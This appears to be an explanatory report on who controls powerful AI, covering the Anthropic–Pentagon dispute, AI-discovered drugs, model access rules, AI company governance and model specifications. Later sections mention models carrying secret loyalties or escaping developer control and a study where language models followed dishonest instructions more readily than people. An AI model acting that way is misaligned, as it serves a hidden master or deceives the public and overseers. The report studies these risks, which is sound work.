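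The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

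### Should a company or the government set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the public can hold the government accountable, since voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but can't vote Amodei out. If every developer attached its own conditions, US military policy would partly depend on which company happened to have the best model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds that armed forces can't plan properly if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

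The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting Anthropic's two conditions would have required the department to give up little except the principle that suppliers don't set conditions.

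Anthropic replies that "lawful" is too weak a limit, because legislators wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could use AI to exploit the gaps in them. The executive branch also decides first what the law permits, sometimes in secret. A company knows things about its product that a general may not, and refusing to sell the product for a use it can't perform safely is ordinary business practice.

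Anthropic's conditions would still be a poor substitute for legislation. They didn't protect foreigners from mass surveillance, the company could drop them at any time, and it had no reliable way to discover a breach. A republican like Pettit would object to people's freedom depending on the goodwill of either Amodei or Hegseth. Congress is the obvious body to set limits, but it hasn't done so. Until it does, a supplier's refusal at least makes the argument public, much as the resignations did in 1973.

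The government's punishment of Anthropic matters more than the lost contract. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought from a competitor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Other developers might accept losing one customer on principle, but they are much less likely to refuse the government anything if it may then try to drive away their other customers too. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the company's request for a rehearing.

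### Regulation by negotiation

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department cited national security risks and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

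The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for the executive using whatever powers it already has to get what it wants from particular companies. In ordinary US regulation, Congress passes a law, an agency publishes a proposed rule, the public comments on it, and the agency explains its final decision, which companies can challenge in court. Meyer and Sitaraman consider presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable.

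Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Using them to control the release of an AI model is an example of what Ramzanali and Lenhart call regulatory debt, the problems that build up when a government keeps relying on laws written for other purposes.

Speed is the main argument for acting this way. A normal regulation can take a year or more, while a developer can release a dangerous model in an afternoon. The government may have been right to suspend access in June. But outsiders can't judge whether it acted because of a real danger, because of its quarrel with Anthropic, or to gain an advantage in another negotiation. Rival developers also can't learn from a private settlement what they must do to avoid the same treatment. Congress could keep the speed and remove much of the secrecy by creating an emergency power that expires after, say, 30 days unless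 the government publishes its reasons and a court agrees.

### Checks on the state itself

Some protections against government misuse of AI already exist, but most of them predate the technology:

| Proposed check | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular uses | EU law prohibits most live facial recognition by police in public places | Military and national security uses are exempt, and Congress has passed no comparable ban |
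| Warrants | US authorities need one for long-term location records held by phone companies | Agencies can buy similar data from brokers |
| Technical staff for legislatures and courts | Congress's audit office has technology specialists, and the US surveillance court can appoint expert advisers | Few of them have the access or computing power to test a frontier model |
| Several suppliers for military AI | The Pentagon has contracts with several developers | This is a purchasing choice it could reverse |
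| Limits on the automated force that one person commands | Older US laws restrict the use of troops against civilians | They don't limit how many machines may obey one person |

Americans have stopped a surveillance system before the government built it. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed combining federal records in one database, but the plan failed after congressional hearings on privacy. The Privacy Act of 1974 later restricted how federal agencies use personal records, and a 1978 law limited their access to bank records. But AI can search many separate databases as if they were one, so keeping records apart protects people less than it used to. Private companies also hold far more data than they did in the 1970s, and those two laws don't limit what they collect. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise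 need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed it.

Police who need a warrant must get a judge's approval before a search. This also limits the number of searches, because a judge who spends an hour on each application can decide only about 2,000 a year. If police used AI to write hundreds of thousands of applications, courts would have to add many more judges, approve applications almost unread, or let AI assess them. A law could avoid that choice by capping the number of people an agency may monitor at once.

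Judges and legislators need technical help to know whether officials are telling them the truth. The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's access to delivered models proved unsupported when a court examined the evidence, but that happened because a wealthy company could pay for the case, which ordinary people under surveillance rarely can. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until lawmakers withdrew its funding in 1995, and could set up a similar office with the power to inspect government AI systems.

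Buying AI from several suppliers gives a government some protection against secret loyalties, but makes any one supplier's refusal less effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. A supplier's conditions restrain a government only if its competitors insist on similar ones or the law requires them.

The limit on one person's command of automated forces matters most for preventing a coup, and it is the furthest from existing. A Pentagon policy first issued in 2012 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but one loyal officer could exercise that judgment for a thousand drones, and the department can rewrite its own policy. The rules for nuclear weapons offer only a partial model. Two officers must act together to launch a US land-based missile, but the president can order the launch alone.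 For automated forces, Congress could require that separate commanders control different units, and that someone the president can't dismiss agree before any unit operates inside the country. The generals would probably object that the delay could get people killed in an emergency. Before the machines entered service, Congress would have to decide how much delay was acceptable.

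## Can new medicines and other benefits come without control by a few?

Cures are probably the most attractive thing that a small group controlling AI could offer in exchange for power. If new medicines depended on one developer getting far ahead of everyone else, many people would accept that lead. So far, little in drug development suggests that new medicines require such a lead. AI does only the first part of the work, and other people can still refuse to cooperate at most of the later steps.

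### One drug, from data to price

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. About 5 million people have it, and the median patient survives three to four years. The pill's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), calls it the first drug candidate discovered and developed with generative AI.

Insilico began by training its models on genetic and chemical measurements from patients with scarred lungs, and on scientific reports and trial results, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. Patients supply the samples for such measurements but rarely have any claim on what companies make from them.

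A system called PandaOmics then ranked the proteins that a drug might act on. Its filters favoured proteins that a small molecule could block and that were new enough for the company to patent. An equally promising but unpatentable protein could have dropped off the list before anyone tested it. Insilico chose TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring, and used a second AI system to generate molecules that would block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that each molecule had to form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in another.

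Researchers still had to make the molecules and test them in animals. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the researchers went from finding the target to choosing a candidate in about 18 months, then ran a placebo-controlled safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost of choosing the candidate at about $150,000 but warns that the speed and cost figures come from the industry itself.

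Up to that point, Insilico made nearly all the decisions. To go further, it needed hospitals to run trials, patients to volunteer, and regulators to approve. Zuojun Xu, the Beijing doctor who leads the final trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the trial's start if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as the stage AI helped with most. A model that found the target and the molecule overnight would have brought the drug to patients only about a year and a half sooner.

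If regulators approve the drug, patents will let Insilico or a licensee block copies of it for some years. The United States has also designated it an orphan drug, a status for rare-disease treatments that brings seven years of market exclusivity. Insilico makes much of its money from deals with larger drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Takeda, so another company could set the price.

Insurers and health services will have some bargaining power over rentosertib's price. The two main existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, which would make them hard to displace, according to *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* in Drug Discovery News. But patients in the rentosertib trial kept taking their usual medicines. If doctors prescribe rentosertib alongside the older drugs, cheap versions of those drugs will do less to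 hold down its price.

### Do the drugs work?

The best published evidence on rentosertib is a randomised trial with 71 patients. For 12 weeks, researchers gave 17 patients a placebo and 18 patients each of three dosing schedules. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The average change in the placebo group was −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6).

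The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml. A rough margin of error for that difference comes from combining the half-widths of the two intervals:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

The true difference could plausibly be anything from about −11 to 248 ml, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug had no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* mistakenly gives 98.4 ml as the improvement over placebo.

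Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The group with the most encouraging lung results also had the highest number of serious adverse events, but the trial had too few patients to show whether the drug caused the extra ones. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common adverse events that made patients stop treatment. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

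In September 2026 the first patient received a dose in a new, much better trial, which will follow 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has far stronger results. In two large trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking it improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) gives rates of 5% and 4% for placebo and about 16% for an older pill. In a later trial against Sotyktu, a rival drug that acts on the same protein, more than 35% of zasocitinib patients ended up with completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, says the US regulator is due to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

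AI's share of the credit is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI, but drug companies already knew that the protein was a good target, and the designers relied heavily on physics simulations. Insilico's own researchers acknowledge that drugs discovered with AI have failed in mid-stage trials about as often as others. AI seems to find candidates faster, but there is no good evidence yet that it finds better ones.

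Neither drug came from a frontier developer. Insilico built its own specialised systems, and Takeda bought zasocitinib from a much smaller company, Nimbus, for $4 billion. The profits may well go to large drug companies, as they often have, but nobody had to dominate AI to produce either medicine. Future medicines could be different if general-purpose models become much better at biology than specialised ones.

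### When the same skill can make weapons

Drug-discovery software has to predict which molecules are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported in 2022 that they had rewarded their software for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and making one would have been much harder than listing it.

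The overlap is at least as close in biology. Someone who understands how a virus gets into human cells can use that knowledge to block it or to help it spread. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for the company's biology model, shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. It lists medicinal chemistry among the beneficial abilities OpenAI tested, while its tests for biological danger include one on the protein shells of AAV, a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

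An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the biological data used to train AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Developers have responded to the risk of misuse mainly by limiting who can use their most capable biological tools. This lets them choose who benefits. A developer that can turn away a terrorist can also turn away a competitor, or a university in a country where it finds applicants hard to vet.

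### Who gets access, and who decides

Developers have four main ways to provide a model:

| Access rule | Who gains | Who is exposed to misuse | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with enough compute to run the model | Everyone, and nobody can recall the copies | The developer, once | Users need no permission, but people at risk can't reverse the release |
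| General paid access | Anyone who can pay and lives where the developer sells | Everyone, though the developer can block requests and close accounts | The developer, continuously | Customers, usually only to the developer |
| Vetted users | Approved organisations and the people they serve | The public, if an approved user abuses the model | The developer's reviewers | Rejected applicants, usually only to the same developer |
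| Internal use only | The developer and anyone it chooses to help | The public, if insiders abuse the model or thieves steal it | The developer's controllers | Nobody outside, since outsiders may not know the model exists |

Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but makes it more useful to anyone who wants power over others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people can use an open model and one in a million would try to cause mass harm with it. The expected number of attempts is 10. With 10,000 vetted users who are just as likely to try, it falls to 0.01. With 20 insiders, it would be almost zero if they were no more likely to try, but exclusive access gives them a temptation that other people don't have. If each had a 1% chance of using the model to seize power, the expected number of attempts would be 0.2, or 20 times the figure for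 vetted users.

A developer can also apply different rules to different abilities of one model. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The version it sold to ordinary customers refused advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full abilities. Most of Astra's benefits could therefore spread while OpenAI held back the most dangerous part. But defenders outside the group, such as hospitals, can't use Astra's full abilities to look for holes in their own networks, although a criminal might find those holes with another model.

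OpenAI applies the vetted-user rule to the whole of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and medicine. When it launched the model in April 2026, OpenAI offered it only to approved business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription doesn't automatically bring access. OpenAI staff review the applications, and the company's *Request access* form says that organisations it can't admit may be eligible later.

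The scheme has become less exclusive. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In October it announced free access for academic laboratories that pass its checks, with up to 30 seats for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). This came six months after Amgen and Moderna gained access.

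At first, people without access to GPT-Rosalind may not have missed much. On BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, OpenAI reported a score of 75.1% for GPT-Rosalind and 73.2% for GPT-5.4, one of its general models. The company also gave everyone a free plugin that links its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. If the gap really was that small, vetting withheld little from either honest or dishonest researchers. OpenAI claimed a broader lead for the June version, but it used a benchmark it had built itself. Buntz (2026) points out in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* that the comparison left out Anthropic's models.

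Free access can create dependence too. A laboratory that reorganises its work around GPT-Rosalind may find it expensive to leave when the free year ends. Marciniak sees a similar risk in the free cloud computing that companies give universities. The computing lets researchers use tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but may steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

### Restrict, release or defend?

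The best argument for restriction is that a developer can release a withheld model later if it finds it was too cautious, but it can't take back published weights if somebody uses them to start an epidemic. People with poor healthcare, who may never have used the model, would probably suffer most in such an epidemic.

Some people think concentrating power would have safety advantages. Hadshar explains their reasoning in her profile for 80,000 Hours. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists couldn't get them, and if one country held all the power, it would have no rival great power to fight. She replies that competing to become that actor could lead everyone to take more risks. Regulation, international coordination and better safety research might reduce these dangers without a single ruler. She isn't sure whether concentration would lower the other risks from AI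 on balance.

Even if concentrating control of AI would keep terrorists from designing viruses, that would justify much less concentration than it seems to. Stopping them requires limiting a narrow set of abilities, not giving one group exclusive use of the AI that runs factories, writes laws and commands armies.

Supporters of wide release worry more about the people who would control a restricted model. A hostile government can't cut off a country that has its own copy of an open-weight model, and a supplier can't triple the price. Independent researchers can study the model without its maker's permission. In cybersecurity, defenders with equally good AI can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. This last argument is weaker for biology, because a virus can spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes longer to test and manufacture.

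Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into society's defences. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They prefer to rely on email filters and other protections that work whoever wrote the message. They also expect restrictions meant to stop AI from spreading to become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and to leave society dependent on a few developers.

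Screening DNA orders is a biological version of this. A company that makes DNA can check each order against known dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, two organisations are using GPT-Rosalind for this work through an OpenAI scheme that pays for approved defenders' access. OpenAI says in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should give such defenders a meaningful advantage. That aim is sensible, but OpenAI still decides which defenders to approve.

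Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on having enough time. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and ministries to adopt it. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, somebody may have to restrict it while others build the defences. Ending the restriction is difficult, because a developer that profits from exclusive access has little reason to decide that the danger has passed.

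New medicines can be shared even if work on weapons is kept secret. Bengio wants laboratories to develop defences against dangerous AI largely in secret, but to share any safe medical uses they find with universities and companies. Hadshar's profile suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe. When it isn't, several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors, would get access so that no one group had a large advantage.

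### Patients, workers and poorer countries

Access alone doesn't protect people who have little power. A laboratory that uses GPT-Rosalind for free, for as long as OpenAI allows it, is in some ways like Pettit's slave with a lenient master. Marciniak considers concentrated power most troubling when the people affected can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or get the decision reviewed. Those four tests give quite different results for patients, workers and poorer countries.

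Patients are fairly well protected at the end of a drug's development. Doctors can read the trial results, and a regulator that doesn't work for the company can reject the drug. A dying patient can't bargain over the price, but a national health service can refuse to pay it. Patients with lung fibrosis can fall back on older drugs, which slow the disease without stopping it. Patients have much less protection at the start of development. Nobody outside the company can see which targets its software discarded, or make the company develop a medicine it doesn't expect to sell.

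Workers have done best where they could negotiate together. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won an agreement that studios couldn't use AI-generated text to reduce their credit or pay, or force them to use AI. Actors negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Spain requires delivery companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules in algorithms that affect working conditions. An EU directive also requires human oversight and review for people who work through digital platforms. Representatives matter because a delivery rider is unlikely to have the expertise to challenge an algorithm alone.

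Changing jobs helps workers less if many employers buy their hiring and scheduling software from the same few suppliers. The writers could bargain partly because studios still needed them. Protections that depend on strikes may not last if AI can do the strikers' work, so workers have good reason to get those protections into law and long-term contracts early.

AI at work can both help and harm the people it affects. In one study that Marciniak cites, warehouse robots reduced severe injuries but increased less severe ones. An employer might see these figures as a clear improvement, but workers who know why minor injuries are rising would want a say in how fast the robots make them work.

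Poorer countries have faced a similar problem with HIV drugs. In 2000 a year's treatment cost $10,000 or more per patient, which most Africans who needed it couldn't afford. The following year the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination of the drugs for about $350 a year. It could copy them because India didn't then grant patents on medicines themselves. Later in 2001, members of the World Trade Organization affirmed that governments could license other manufacturers to make patented drugs without the patent owner's consent. Governments could use this power in bargaining even if they never issued a license.

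The same method would still work for a pill discovered by AI, because a patent has to describe the invention and another manufacturer can follow the description. It would not work for a model on a developer's servers. A health ministry could license a local company to use GPT-Rosalind, but the licence would be useless unless OpenAI handed over a copy. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to generic drugs. They give a country an alternative if a developer refuses access or raises the price, provided the country has the compute and the scientists to use them.

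Some countries also bear the burdens of AI that serves people elsewhere. Data centres near Santiago, Chile, have led to conflicts over water. Chile's Second Environmental Court required one project's environmental assessment to consider climate effects, so people there did get a review. But Chile is richer than most of the countries in question, and its courts had authority over the site. They would have no comparable authority over a decision in San Francisco to reject a Chilean laboratory's application for access.

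Before a drug company can test a medicine on people, an ethics committee has to approve the trial, and it can withdraw approval later. AI developers could give a similar outside panel, including scientists from poorer countries, the power to overrule them when they refuse to give a laboratory access. The panel could examine the security concerns in private and still give the laboratory reasons it could respond to.

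## What checks can be built into AI companies and their models?

An outside panel like that would achieve little if a developer's chief executive could ignore or dissolve it. At several of the largest AI developers, nobody can overrule the chief executive without his consent.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Whoever has most of the votes can therefore decide who runs the company. Technology founders often keep a majority by giving themselves a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10% of the shares and each carries ten votes, while all other shares carry one, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology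 companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

| Developer | Who controls the votes | Who could replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% in 2025 | Nobody, unless Zuckerberg agreed |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody, unless Musk agreed |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half between them in 2025 | Page and Brin, through the board |
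| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors | The company's directors, or the Foundation by replacing them |
| Anthropic | A trust for four of the seven board seats, and the founders for most other votes | The trust's four directors, if they all agreed |

Zuckerberg and Musk are the chief executives of companies they control, which protects them from being removed. Page and Brin could remove Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but they don't answer to anyone either.

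Outside shareholders can still complain, but at Meta they didn't have the votes to make Zuckerberg act. For years, some of them raised concerns about children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### What happened when OpenAI's board tried

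On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they thought he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so because a nonprofit board controlled the company and its investors had no vote.

The directors gave the staff few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been planning to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

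So a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be useless if the company would collapse without him. The directors might have done better if they had explained their decision or if the staff had been less worried about their shares. But neither would have helped much if Microsoft could still have hired everyone and continued the same work.

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 tested a different check, nonprofit control, which the company had planned to end. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, sued, and in March a federal judge refused to block the plan before trial. But OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. After talks with them, it announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

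Under the arrangement OpenAI completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop a model's release. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The attorneys general got concessions because OpenAI needed their approval and couldn't dismiss them.

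### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. When it listed on 19 November 2026, it had five classes of shares, only one of which the public could buy. Two of the other classes consist of a single share each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, owns the share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds the other share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors.

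The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but it can replace its directors until it has four who are willing to do so. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They are entitled to advance notice of some major decisions, a right that was part of the trust's original design (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

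These checks work only if the trust keeps its board seats filled. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so in a tied vote on whether to release a model, he could have overruled all three of the trust's directors.

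The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. The seven founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. But any four of them can direct 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, and four founders own less than 6% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which won't reduce this power. If the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. They lose this voting power only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if three remained, two of them would be a majority.

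Seven people are still better than one. Someone at Anthropic who wanted to misuse this voting power would need three allies, whereas Musk would need none. The seven are not very independent of one another, though. They left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and they have stayed united since. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

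It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders do so with the support of employees, who have a special class of shares that vote on a few matters. Their votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops could not find this power in the company's charter before the listing and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. At Anthropic, a popular chief executive and his staff might be able to overrule the trust just by voting, whereas the same alliance at OpenAI defeated the board only after employees threatened to resign.

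Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The criticism is fair if the danger is a technical accident, but Bernanke's experience of running an institution with enormous powers delegated by Congress may help the trust prevent an abuse of power.

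Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives directors a defence if shareholders accuse them of sacrificing profit for safety, but it does little to force them to make that sacrifice. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for neglecting the balance.

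The trust's directors would also have to think about money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised another $107 billion in November. The board could therefore hold back a dangerous model and still pay the next year's bills, but it couldn't pay the whole $895 billion without a lot of new revenue. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the trust exists in case he or a successor doesn't.

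### Employees who might refuse or speak out

Anthropic, worth more than a trillion dollars, had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, which gives each of them unusual leverage.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the employees had no way of making that promise permanent, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

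Protest also depends on employees knowing what their company is doing and being free to talk about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company. It abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it.

Since January 2026, a California law has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers. Developers may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage from things like biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive fits this definition poorly, because it is still under the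 control of the person in charge. An engineer who found one might have to rely on more general laws that protect people who report a crime, and would then have to identify which crime the model involved.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover more employees and a broader range of dangers, including those to national security. Anthropic's listing also brings its staff under a federal law against retaliation at public companies. That law is about fraud, so it might protect someone who revealed that Anthropic had lied to investors about a model, but not someone who reported only that they thought the model was dangerous.

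Automating research would weaken all of these protections, because fewer people would know what was going on. Suppose 100 employees know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. With five employees, it is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. Employees influence one another, so 87% is probably too high for a company where everyone admires the boss. But a plotter could still greatly reduce the chance of being reported, without firing anybody, by giving the sensitive work to AI.

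A threat to walk out, like the one that brought Altman back, would also carry less weight.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused to help with a coup, one answer is to train the AI to refuse too. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the published documents that describe how their models should behave. It also recommends that models doing AI research refuse requests to bypass security or insert secret loyalties.

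Anthropic has a specification for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version says that people seizing power have historically needed "many hands" to help them, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme seizures of power is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

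The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are less direct. OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes", but these are mainly company commitments about how people may use the models. The instructions to the models themselves focus more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from businesses that build on its models, which in turn take priority over the user's. They also tell the models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

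A model that judges legitimacy for itself could judge wrongly, and might refuse to help a legitimate government put down a coup. Leaving the judgment to the developer makes the model more predictable, but offers no protection against the developer. Anthropic's rules seem safer for preventing a power grab, with two large exceptions. First, the constitution covers Claude models for general use but doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models, which could be the ones a plotter would most want. Second, Claude can refuse an order from Anthropic's executives as a conscientious objector, but it is not supposed to resist retraining, so they could then train a version that obeys.

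Written rules are also weak evidence of what models do. The psychologist Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models dishonest instructions, such as to misreport income for tax. The models carried out blatantly dishonest instructions much more often than the people did, and added safeguards reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, and cheating on tax is very different from overthrowing a government. But the experiment directly tests Forethought's concern that AI will do things a human employee would refuse to do.

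Testing models on power grabs is harder because hardly anyone would ask outright for help with one. A plotter would ask for a duty roster, then a legal memo on emergency powers, then a list of officers due for promotion. Each request could be innocent, and different copies of the model might handle each one. A useful test would have to spread a plot across many conversations and also measure how often the model refused an honest official making similar requests.

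### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that depends less on a developer's own values. They want AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users want them to. They call an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". Because an AI can't fear prison as a human henchman can, they argue that the law should place duties directly on AI systems, without giving them rights, and that governments shouldn't put AI henchmen in positions where they could do serious harm.

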